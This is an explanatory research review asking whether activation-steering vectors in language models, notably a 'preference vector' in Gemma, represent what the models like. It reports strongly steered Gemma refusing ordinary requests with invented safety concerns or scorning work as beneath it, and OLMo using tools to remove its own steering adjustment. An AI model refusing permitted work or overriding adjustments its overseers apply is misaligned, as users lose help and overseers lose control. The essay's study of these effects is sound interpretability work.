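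The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which Gemma was undecided. Part of the difference may be where the researchers steered. The earlier report took its direction from layer 31 of Gemma's 62 layers, and the probe predicts utilities best around layer 32. Gilg and colleagues later found that steering works best in earlier layers, mainly between 17 and 26 with a peak at 23, and stops working after layer 35.

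If the researchers steer both tasks at once, a shift toward the first task could mean that Gemma likes it more, likes the second less, or both. Steering only one task leaves the other as a fixed comparison. It also helps rule out the possibility that the vector just makes a task's words harder to process, because then adding it and subtracting it should both make Gemma less likely to choose the task.

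Steering one task still changed the chance that the model chose it by about 50 percentage points across the full range from subtracting the vector to adding it. In pairs with a harmful task, adding the vector raised that chance about as much as subtracting it lowered it. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all the effect came from subtracting the vector. Adding it left the chance at around 50%, roughly where it would be without steering.

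This is awkward for the preference reading, because someone who comes to like one harmless task more should pick it over another more often. Perhaps the Assistant already finds most harmless tasks about as acceptable as it can, leaving little room for improvement. Or the vector may work partly as a warning sign, so that subtracting it makes a harmless task look objectionable. Either way, Gilg and colleagues' near-total control over harmless pairs probably comes more from subtracting the vector on one task than from adding it on the other.

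### Does the vector follow content or liking?

On the association reading, the vector would mark content that Gemma tends to choose, such as equations or story prompts. One way to check this is to test how well the text alone predicts Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This probe predicted utilities less well than the probe on the model's own activations, for both Gemma and Qwen, and the gap was wider on new topics.

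The comparison depends heavily on the choice of encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* originally used a very small one, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A commenter called the comparison unfair and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which Gilg and colleagues then adopted. It did nearly as well as a probe on base Gemma, the version not yet trained as an assistant. So much of what Gemma prefers can be predicted from what a task is about. Even the remaining gap may have a mundane explanation. As the exchange under the report acknowledges, training as an assistant may simply teach a model to gather more information about a request at the token where the probe reads it.

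A better control is to keep the task the same and change what the model favours. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma "You hate cheese" or "You adore cheese" and gave it tasks such as a maths problem about cheese. They measured how far each instruction changed Gemma's choice of the task and the probe's score for it. Across eight subjects, the two changes correlated at 0.86. Both instructions mention cheese, so they should have moved the score the same way if the probe only detected that cheese was a prominent topic.

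In a harder version, the instruction gave Gemma one reason to choose the problem and one reason to avoid it. For example, before seeing a maths problem about cheese, Gemma might read that it loved cheese and found maths tedious, or the reverse. The instruction left open how much the cheese should count against the maths, so it didn't determine the choice. Over 48 combinations, the probe's scores still tracked Gemma's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. This comes close to one feature of a preference, the ability to weigh different kinds of considerations on one scale.

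In the last of these tests, Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies in two versions that differed by only one sentence. For example, the character either was fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. They then scored 50 tasks under both versions and checked which task's score differed most. On Gemma, it was the task that matched the changed sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons. In the other four, according to the earlier report, that task came second to a similar one. On Qwen, it was the matching task in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both failures involved the same maths problem.

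These results are hard to explain if the vector represents fixed properties of tasks. They leave a subtler descriptive reading open, on which the vector represents the fact that the character in the prompt would like this task. A novelist keeps track of such facts about a character without sharing the character's tastes. For the vector to be more than that, it has to influence what the model does, which is why the steering result is needed as well. (Whether the resulting preference belongs to the model or to the character is a further problem.)

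### Where the evidence is weaker

The method failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than it predicted Gemma's. The difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and also tried strengths up to 40 times larger at the layer where the probe worked best, but the difference never exceeded 0.17. They tested only ten pairs, so they could have missed a modest effect, but they are very unlikely to have missed one as large as Gemma's.

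One explanation is Qwen's architecture, which sends each token through only some of the model's components. Other researchers have found that adding a single direction has weaker effects on models of this kind. Another explanation is that a probe may find the wrong direction for steering even when the right one exists. Suppose that liked and disliked tasks differ on average by 1 in each of two activation values, but the second value varies more for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 9 compared with 1 for the first. The best predictor then gives the second value one-ninth the weight of the first. Steering with those weights would barely change the second value, even though liked and disliked tasks differ equally in both.

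Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three smaller models. They built a series of directions from the noise-adjusted predictor to the plain difference between averages, and compared their steering effects at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for prediction was. So Qwen may still have a direction that controls its choices, despite the failure on that model, but the claim about control rests on one model.

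The text encoder also did better in some tests than the overall comparison suggests. Gilg and colleagues tested both probes on harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. When scores were measured at the end of the user's message, the encoder's probe separated the two groups better than the preference vector did. It was also competitive at separating true statements from false ones. Gemma strongly avoids harmful requests, so harmfulness is an important part of its preferences, yet the encoder, which makes no choices, could detect it. The evidence that the vector is evaluative therefore comes mainly from how its scores change with the prompt.

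The range of strengths is a smaller problem. Gilg and colleagues planned to stop at a strength of 5% but extended the displayed range to 6% after seeing the results, so they call the range exploratory. The extension could have made the figures of 1% and 99% more extreme, but it could hardly have created the effect, since they report large swings at 5% too. They chose the layer on one set of 50 pairs and tested it on a separately drawn set of 150, though some tasks appeared in both.

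Another difficulty is that the vector isn't the only direction of its kind. Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted utilities for familiar topics almost as well as the first, but they were far less accurate on new topics, so they seem to have relied on features of particular topics. But when prompts changed Gemma's preferences, the second direction tracked the new preferences nearly as closely as the first did (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58).

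Gemma doesn't seem to need the vector either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token while Gemma was choosing, 98 to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more of them. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation behind a choice is spread over many directions, though they acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to tell us much. So they claim to have found a preference vector, but don't claim it is the only one.

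### Liked, salient or next to be done?

A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested that the probe might have found a direction for whatever is "likely to be the focus of the next part". After a prompt with two tasks, the text that follows will be about one of them. Such a direction would predict which one, and adding it to a task's words would make the model continue with that task, whether or not the model liked it.

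The reply was that the probe works on single tasks. If the prompt contains only one task, that task comes next whether Gemma likes it or not, so a simple marker for the next task would be the same every time and couldn't predict utilities. This rules out a simple marker, but not a graded signal for how likely Gemma is to do the task. Gemma usually responds to a harmful request with a refusal and to a maths problem with a solution, so such a signal would vary in much the same way as its utilities.

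Gilg and colleagues also studied how Gemma chooses between tasks. They ran the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. In one sample, this made Gemma switch tasks about 84% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, but was still 75% when it contained the original tasks labeled "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B". So the activations at the end of the message encode both the position of the task to pick and which task it is.

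Steering the tasks' words worked between layers 17 and 26, before the layers where copying one layer at a time had its main effect (28 to 34). This suggests that the preference vector feeds into the choice and isn't a record of a choice Gemma has already made. This order doesn't rule out an earlier marker that singles out one task, since that would also feed into the choice.

The results of steering in open conversation are harder to reconcile with such a marker. Without steering, Gemma cooperated with ordinary requests. Strong negative steering made it refuse them and invent safety concerns, while strong positive steering made it assert its own preferences and turn away work it considered beneath it. Its stated willingness went from 0 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the vector meant "do this next", strong positive steering should have made Gemma start on the work. Its contempt does look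 like a stance for or against something, but Gemma could also be playing a haughty character. The same direction affects how willing Gemma is to fulfil harmful requests.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on task salience. On balance, the vector seems to represent more than salience, because "You hate cheese" makes cheese more salient but lowers the score. It may represent something closer to approval or willingness than to wanting.

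### Is it good, or is it true?

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on tasks. The average scores of true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations when measured at the end of a user's message, with Gemma as the Assistant. This is odd for a measure of which tasks a model likes. One explanation is that models use a common signal for things they favour and things they accept as true.

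Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that such a direction exists. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements of value, such as that abortion should be a legal option, and had it support or oppose each one. Using a subset with roughly equal numbers of supported and opposed statements, they found the direction along which the activations varied most, without fitting a probe to the answers. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision. No other direction from the same analysis had a correlation above 0.3.

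Steering along this direction changed how strongly the model supported the statements. It also changed whether the model classed news headlines as positive or negative, even though the answer letters were now "M" and "N" instead of "A" and "B". When Lu and colleagues then had the model choose between two words, steering affected choices between a positive and a negative word, such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The word pairs alone would fit the association reading, because steering might just make positive words more likely. The headline result is harder to explain that way, because neither letter has a positive meaning.

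Lu and colleagues next had the model judge neutral statements about the order of letters, such as that "a" comes before "b", and again found the main direction of variation in its judgments. The activations' positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along the direction from the value statements. For a third direction, from judgments of whether words were positive or negative, the correlation was 0.964. They named the common direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both what the model finds good and what it accepts as true.

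The correlations may exaggerate the overlap, because any two directions that cleanly separate the true letter statements from the false ones will correlate strongly, even if they differ in other ways. The effect on reasoning is better evidence. When Lu and colleagues steered against the correct answer, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house". On a question about toads and frogs, its answer emphasized their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes". The axis had similar effects in all eight models they tested. In smaller models it matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, so it seems to track what the model judges to be true rather than what is true.

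Steering raised average support across statements on many topics, as we would expect if it made the model agree with whatever it was shown. Steering a preference would have raised support for some statements and lowered it for others. Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis controls whether the model endorses or rejects a proposition. So approval is a serious alternative explanation for the preference vector. Adding a signal of approval to one task's words could make Gemma choose that task, and such a signal would also explain the scores for true statements.

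### Emotion vectors in Claude

Evidence from Claude suggests that directions computed without choice data can also change a model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from the activations. Separately, they asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

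Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74). Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model on the words of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had picked over another half the time would now be picked about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the emotion's original correlation with Claude's choices (0.85).

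Like steering one task at a time, this design has the advantage of attaching the emotion to only some of the options. But adding bliss to the words "format data into tables" may change what the activity seems to be like rather than how much Claude favours that kind of activity. Claude also only said which activity it would prefer, without having to do it.

### Choosing between two rooms with the same description

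In most steering experiments, the vector is still active when the model chooses, or has changed the words the model reads before choosing. Berg and Kaiser (2026) avoid both in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. Their vector is for valence, meaning how good or bad a psychological state is. They computed it from short first-person passages about states such as contentment, relief, frustration and dread.

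As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers for each token that the attention steps for later tokens will use. This store is the key-value cache. If researchers steer while the model processes a passage, they alter what goes into the cache, and the altered numbers stay there after the steering has stopped. The main experiment has four steps:

1. The model writes short passages about being in two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six about each zone. There is no steering.
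2. The researchers run the finished conversation through the model again. This time they add the valence vector, but only during the passages about one zone.
3. They switch the steering off and ask which zone the model would like to continue in.
4. They compare its answer with the answer it gives when they run the same conversation through without steering.

Every word is the same in both cases. In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other, with larger effects at greater strengths. Neither the descriptions nor steering that continues into the answer can explain this. In a related experiment, Berg and Kaiser steered while the model was writing, which made the passages more pleasant or more frightening, and this also affected the later choice. Association would most naturally work through such changes in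 the text, which the first experiment rules out by keeping the words the same.

Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If steering had only made a zone stand out, or made its name more likely, that zone should have been the more common answer to both questions. Directions for other contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor or large and small, had smaller effects than the valence direction in these five models. Most models could still accurately repeat the first passage about a zone after steering, so the vector hadn't simply corrupted their record of the text.

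The two models without a reliable effect were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, the model whose choices the preference vector controls. At high strengths, Gemma tended to avoid a steered zone whether the steering was positive or negative. The two findings therefore don't yet support each other in a single model, but they don't contradict each other either, because the vectors, tasks and timing were all different.

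### Good for whom?

An evaluative representation is supposed to represent how favourable something is to the model itself. Berg and Kaiser tested this by rewriting the conversations so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering during Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they tested. When the model and Maya both visited zones in the same conversation, the model gave somewhat more weight to its own visits when making its own choice, and to Maya's when predicting hers. But steering also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it affected the model's own choice.

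Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which anyone choosing can use. This is weaker than a full preference. Someone who believes a café is pleasant will expect strangers to choose it and may choose it too, but this can reflect a belief about the café rather than a preference for it. Similarly, a model could represent a zone as the kind of place people like and then answer as a person would. The model also gives up nothing by choosing one of two meaningless labels over the other.

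The effect seems to depend on training. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages in the development of OLMo-2-32B and found that the effect was very small in the base model and became much larger during preference optimisation, the stage in which developers train a model to favour answers that raters preferred over ones they rejected. The valence vector was nearly the same at every stage. Training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices, which is roughly how a descriptive representation could come to play an evaluative role. But the base model may also just be bad at answering such questions, since it responded little to the emotional tone of the written passages, which it should have been able to use.

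The last experiment let OLMo-2-32B control its own steering. The model first wrote some text under an unexplained "adjustment", which was either the valence vector or a random direction. It then had eight opportunities to use two tools, one that applied the adjustment and one that removed it. From the second opportunity onwards, the adjustment was on unless the model removed it.

| Adjustment | Opportunities on which the model removed it |
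|---|---|
| Negative valence, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative valence, half strength | about 21% |
| Positive valence | 4–5% |
| Random directions | about 7% |

In one conversation the model wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and removed the steering adjustment in the same reply. A change in how the model describes itself can't explain the removal, which also isn't a choice between two words in the prompt. But the experiment doesn't separate steering's effect on the model's internal state from its effect on the text. Under negative steering the model writes gloomy text, and an assistant that has learned to give helpful answers might remove whatever is spoiling them, just as it would correct a formatting error.

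The model showed much less interest in positive steering. When the adjustment was positive at full strength, the model applied it at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering beforehand. That difference could easily be chance. Similarly, with Gemma's harmless tasks, subtracting the preference vector made the model less likely to choose a task, but adding it had little effect. If these vectors moved options along a single scale of liking, we would expect attraction to be as easy to produce as avoidance. Learned avoidance of bad-looking requests and text would explain the asymmetry, and assistants receive a lot of training to avoid both.

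## Must a direction that steers behaviour be something the model itself uses?

Steering with the preference vector controlled nearly all of Gemma's choices between tasks, but removing the vector changed almost none of them. These results are compatible because adding a vector can change behaviour even if the unsteered model doesn't normally use that vector to produce the behaviour. Steering therefore doesn't directly test whether the model uses the vector.

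Suppose that a model chooses the train over the coach whenever 2a + b is above 0, where a and b are two of the numbers in its activation. On ordinary prompts, a varies between −1 and 1 depending on what the model has read about the journey, and b is always 0. Every ordinary choice therefore depends on a. Now an experimenter steers with the vector (0, 1), which affects only b, at strength 3. The sum becomes 2a + 3, which is at least 1, so the model always takes the train. Steering along b is sufficient to make the model choose the train, but b played no part in any choice it made before. (Pushing a car will also move it, although the car normally runs on its engine.)

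Real models could have many directions like b. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and training mainly shapes how a model responds to the combinations that occur in practice. An experimenter can add any combination, including ones that don't.

### One direction with four effects

Researchers often infer the second claim from the first using the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a well-trained language model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested two parts of the hypothesis, as stated by Chris Olah of Anthropic in 2024. One is that a longer step in a direction means more of the same concept. The other is that adding two directions combines their concepts, so "feedback" plus "informal writing style" should give informal feedback.

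Hewitt's first experiment produced a single direction that steered a language model toward four different tasks, with only one task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Increasing the strength therefore produced a different behaviour instead of strengthening the same one. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task, but whose sum steered it toward an unrelated third task.

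This weakens the inference from "this vector raises liking" to "this vector represents liking". Suppose a vector makes a model pick more railway tasks at strength 2. If the linear hypothesis held, strength 1 would have a weaker effect of the same kind, and we could say what the vector represents without mentioning its strength. We can't do that for Hewitt's direction, because "negative sentiment" describes it at only one of the four strengths. A researcher who had tried only one strength would have missed the other effects. Similarly, adding a vector for liking to a vector for railways may not produce a liking for railways.

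The experiments refute the hypothesis as a general rule by showing that such directions exist, but they don't measure how often a researcher would find one by accident.

### Were Hewitt's vectors too artificial?

Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps until it has the desired effect. He sees no reason to call them more artificial than a difference between averages or an autoencoder feature, even though those come from activations that the model produced by itself. He says that averages of activations in a space with so many dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who cares about the distinction to define it precisely, and allows that a good definition may exist.

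The point about performance doesn't help him much, because how well a vector steers is a separate question from whether the model uses it. But he is right to ask for a definition. One option is to measure how far the model's own activations move when its behaviour changes without steering, then test whether steering by that amount has the same effect.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made this comparison in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and then a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the answers so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". To make a steering vector, they averaged the outputs of certain attention heads on correct prompts. They then added this vector at the last token of shuffled prompts to restore the right answer.

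The reference intervention copied the correct prompt's activations into the last token at the chosen layer and every later layer, which made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the effects of three smaller interventions as percentages of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
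| Copy the correct prompt's activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at full size | 54.4% | 82.4% |

At full size, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering by a natural amount had almost no effect, so the successful vector wasn't recreating the state the model reaches at that point when it does the task properly. This supports Hewitt's suspicion that the usual vectors aren't especially natural either.

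However, Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The models may represent the task at other tokens or across several layers, which would explain why copying even the models' own activation once had no effect.

The direction mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other directions of the same length had little or no helpful effect. In Qwen, three of the four worked at least as well as the intended vector (61 to 67%), and only the random one was clearly worse. Using only random directions as controls would have made Qwen's vector look far more specific than it was.

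In a test that bears more directly on preferences, Shih and colleagues changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones. If a vector made a model favour an outcome, its effect should move with that outcome to the new label. Berg and Kaiser's valence vector passed a comparable check, because its effect reversed when they asked the model which zone it would avoid.

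### Directions that models do use

The linear hypothesis can fail as a general rule and still hold in some cases. Hewitt cites a distinction between a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which only some are. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The claim that a model has a direction for its preferences requires only the weak version.

Shih and colleagues also give a clear example of an internal state that a model uses. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. Just after the model wrote this bit, they changed its internal representation and left the written text unchanged. If the model computes its next step from that representation, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

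It did in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar random changes. When the researchers kept the altered state and changed the next move, the answer changed to match the new move. This is much stronger evidence than a single changed answer, because a push towards one particular answer would have had the same effect whatever the next move was. One or two directions were enough to produce the full effect.

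They then tried ordinary steering on the same model. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% from changing the bit. But only 6 to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that stored the bit. So two interventions can look alike in a model's answers when only one of them directly changes the state that the model reads. (Later layers may still have turned the steering vector into that state, which Shih and colleagues don't rule out.)

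Models might also represent evaluations roughly linearly, judging from how they represent emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) had two models classify Reddit comments by emotion and measured how easily a linear classifier could tell each pair of emotions apart. They used these measurements as distances to draw a map of the emotions, which resembled one psychologists have made from human ratings of pleasantness and intensity. The match was statistically significant at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. The map was slightly curved, but straight lines approximated it well. This shows that the activations have a simple arrangement, but not that the models use it to make choices.

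In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied directions that models write themselves. Each neuron, a single unit within a layer, adds some amount of a fixed direction to the residual stream. By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These directions are clearly natural to the model, but that doesn't make a vector that an experimenter computed from data natural too. A preference also needn't correspond to any one neuron.

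### When steering fails or reverses

Steering works too irregularly for its success to be a good guide to what a model represents. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined how consistently steering vectors work and how well they carry over to new settings. As Braun reports, some behaviours proved impossible to steer, and even vectors that worked on average had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. An average can therefore hide the fact that a vector makes a model favour railways on most prompts and avoid them on the rest.

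Braun investigated why steering is sometimes unreliable in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences in activations between individual pairs of contrasting answers pointed in similar directions. When the differences point in dissimilar directions, their average may describe few of them. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

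Bhattarai and Alhanai found a related predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio of the activations used to make the vector:

ratio = (length of v)² / (variance with the property + variance without it)

If the two averages are 4 apart and the variances add up to 8, the ratio is 16/8, or 2. If the variances add up to 32, the ratio is 0.5. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction, and the ratio closely followed how well v matched that direction (0.91). This is encouraging for vectors from clean data, but the setup assumes that a true direction exists, which is the point in dispute.

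In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the readout that a model normally uses after its last layer to activations from earlier layers, and counted how often the right answer ranked first. Over 24 pairs of concepts, the highest rate at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked, depending on the model. In Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 for continents, but typically by less than 0.01 for concepts where the readout rarely found the answer, such as whether a number is odd or even.

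So steering worked best where the activations already pointed towards the words the model was about to produce, as the association reading predicts. Billa's tests all used one-word completions, so the result may not hold for longer tasks or real choices. The association reading also fits the preference vector poorly, because that vector worked best in fairly early layers, and later layers must have processed it before Gemma answered.

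Billa's results also show that a failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. For sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network could recover the next word from Gemma-2-2B's activations at layer 5 with 91% accuracy, yet ordinary steering at the middle layer had no effect. The activations contained the information, but in a form that adding a straight direction couldn't use. The same might be true of preferences in Qwen-3.5-122B, which Gilg and colleagues failed to steer.

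### Pushing activations outside their usual range

Strong steering can produce activations unlike any the model has in normal use. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation, or longer, to have the desired effect. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations from ordinary text lie on or near a curved surface, and that the rest of the model handles an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface.

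*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined a model's predictions for numbers drawn from distributions with different averages but the same spread. Steering in a straight line from one average to another pushed the predictions far from any distribution with that spread. Steering along the curve of the model's own activations kept them much closer to one. If liking and disliking also lie on a curve, a straight push from one towards the other could pass through states that are neither liking nor disliking.

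*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. The idea is that prompts are made of whole tokens, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift from one point almost surely misses all the others.

By itself this proves little about preferences, because even a tiny random disturbance would produce activations that no prompt can reproduce. The experiments are more informative. The researchers added a persona vector for "evil" to three small models and searched the vocabulary for tokens that would reproduce the steered activations. Even the closest tokens left a large gap. They mostly spelled out the original prompt, and when the researchers ran them without steering, the model gave its usual harmless advice. So the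 steered state was a distorted version of the original one and didn't resemble the state from a more sinister prompt of the same length.

A model can recover from an abnormal activation and write a sensible answer, so fluent text doesn't show that the activation was normal either. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) that natural activations lie in "basins", regions where later layers reduce the effect of small disturbances. They compared natural activations with artificial ones that had the same averages, variances and correlations. At many layers the artificial ones shrank while the natural ones grew, but over further layers the model gradually came to treat the artificial activations like natural ones.

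Finlayson and colleagues suggest that steering moves activations from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin and activations from compliant answers into another. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. In this case, steering seems to reach a region that the model uses for the same behaviour. Basins might also explain Hewitt's first result, since a straight line could cross several of them in turn. Neither Hewitt nor Finlayson and colleagues tested this explanation.

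When steering takes an activation far outside its usual range, the model's answer depends on how its later layers handle inputs unlike those they were trained on. This may be why Gemma rated its willingness at 12 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model in this state might pick a railway task because it can no longer compare the options, or because the steering happens to make one answer letter more likely. Neither would be a preference or show what the model favours without steering.

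### Better evidence that a model uses a direction

If a model uses a direction, its position along that direction should change when its behaviour changes for ordinary reasons. In the example of the train and the coach, b stays at 0 whatever the model chooses, so measuring b without steering would show that it doesn't explain the choices. The preference vector does much better, since its scores followed Gemma's choices when prompts changed what Gemma favoured. A direction that both follows and controls behaviour is a much better candidate for something the model uses than a direction that does only one of these.

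The effect should also appear at moderate strengths and grow steadily as the strength increases. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) offers a practical test of whether a strength is moderate, which counts a steered activation as outside the usual range if it lies further from the centre of the distribution than 95% of ordinary activations. Finlayson and colleagues' artificial activations suggest that passing this test is a minimum requirement, because later layers can process an activation unusually even when its statistics are ordinary. Comparing the size of the steering with the length of the activation can also mislead. Gilg and colleagues' steering was at most 6% of that length, but it is more relevant to compare it with how much Gemma's activations normally differ along the steering vector between a task it likes and one it dislikes.

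Removing a direction tests the second claim more directly than adding it does. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes a vector that makes models use tools less. When the researchers removed it from otherwise unsteered models, tool use rose above its normal level in every case, so the vector had probably already been reducing tool use. But at the steps where unsteered models called a tool, some activations pointed along the vector and others against it, which suggests that it didn't simply represent an intention to avoid tools.

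If removing a direction changes nothing, as with the preference vector, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also represent the same evaluation along other directions.

The case that a model uses a direction is also stronger if vectors obtained in different ways agree, but it isn't enough for them to have the same effect on behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that some directions have no effect on later layers. If no later layer uses the third number in an activation, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, so no test of the model's answers could show which one represents the trait.

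For five traits in two models, one study compared two steering vectors: the difference between average activations and the direction along which the activations varied most. The similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions, yet their effects on the text differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors with no effect would also give this result, so it is convincing only where both vectors clearly change the trait. But Braun also found that seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions and steered about equally well.

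Vectors that point in different directions may still work through the same parts of a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that different methods of steering refusal rely on a shared circuit, a set of connected components in later layers, although the methods gave different results for what some of its attention heads contribute. A shared circuit is better evidence than similar answers, because several methods independently lead to the same components. For preferences, researchers could compare a vector fitted to a model's choices with one computed from stories about emotions. If both changed the same choices through the same later components, it would be hard to dismiss either vector as an accident of how it was made.

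## Do measured preferences motivate a model beyond the choice itself?

Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference vector to Gemma's choices between pairs of tasks. If those choices have little to do with how Gemma behaves elsewhere, steering with the vector could control them perfectly and still reveal little about Gemma's preferences. The studies in this section test the measure of preference that steering studies rely on. Without steering any model, they check whether a ranking inferred from forced choices predicts anything else a model does.

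### Why a consistent ranking might guide nothing else

A direction in a model's activations might control how it compares options in a forced choice without affecting anything else it does. A dog show judge can likewise rank spaniels consistently without wanting to own one. A forced choice requires the model to compare two options, but when the same model writes an essay, nothing requires it to work out how good the consequences of a good essay would be, or to let that affect the next word.

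Researchers have seen gaps like this with simpler measures. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in a word association test, but doesn't systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs.

We usually expect people to work harder for a prize they want than for one they don't care about. We can test a language model's preferences the same way.

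### Writing for a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered prizes for good writing to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of 60 giant pandas or of 60 people from a particular country. Three of the four groups of outcomes were about saving members of a religion, a species or a nationality, and the fourth was about political policies.

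Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to these choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and group. By the usual standard, these models had clear preferences.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and postmortems (reports on what went wrong in an incident), and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry was the best. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided which was better.

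Work for the highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check that the writing's quality could change at all.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
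| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

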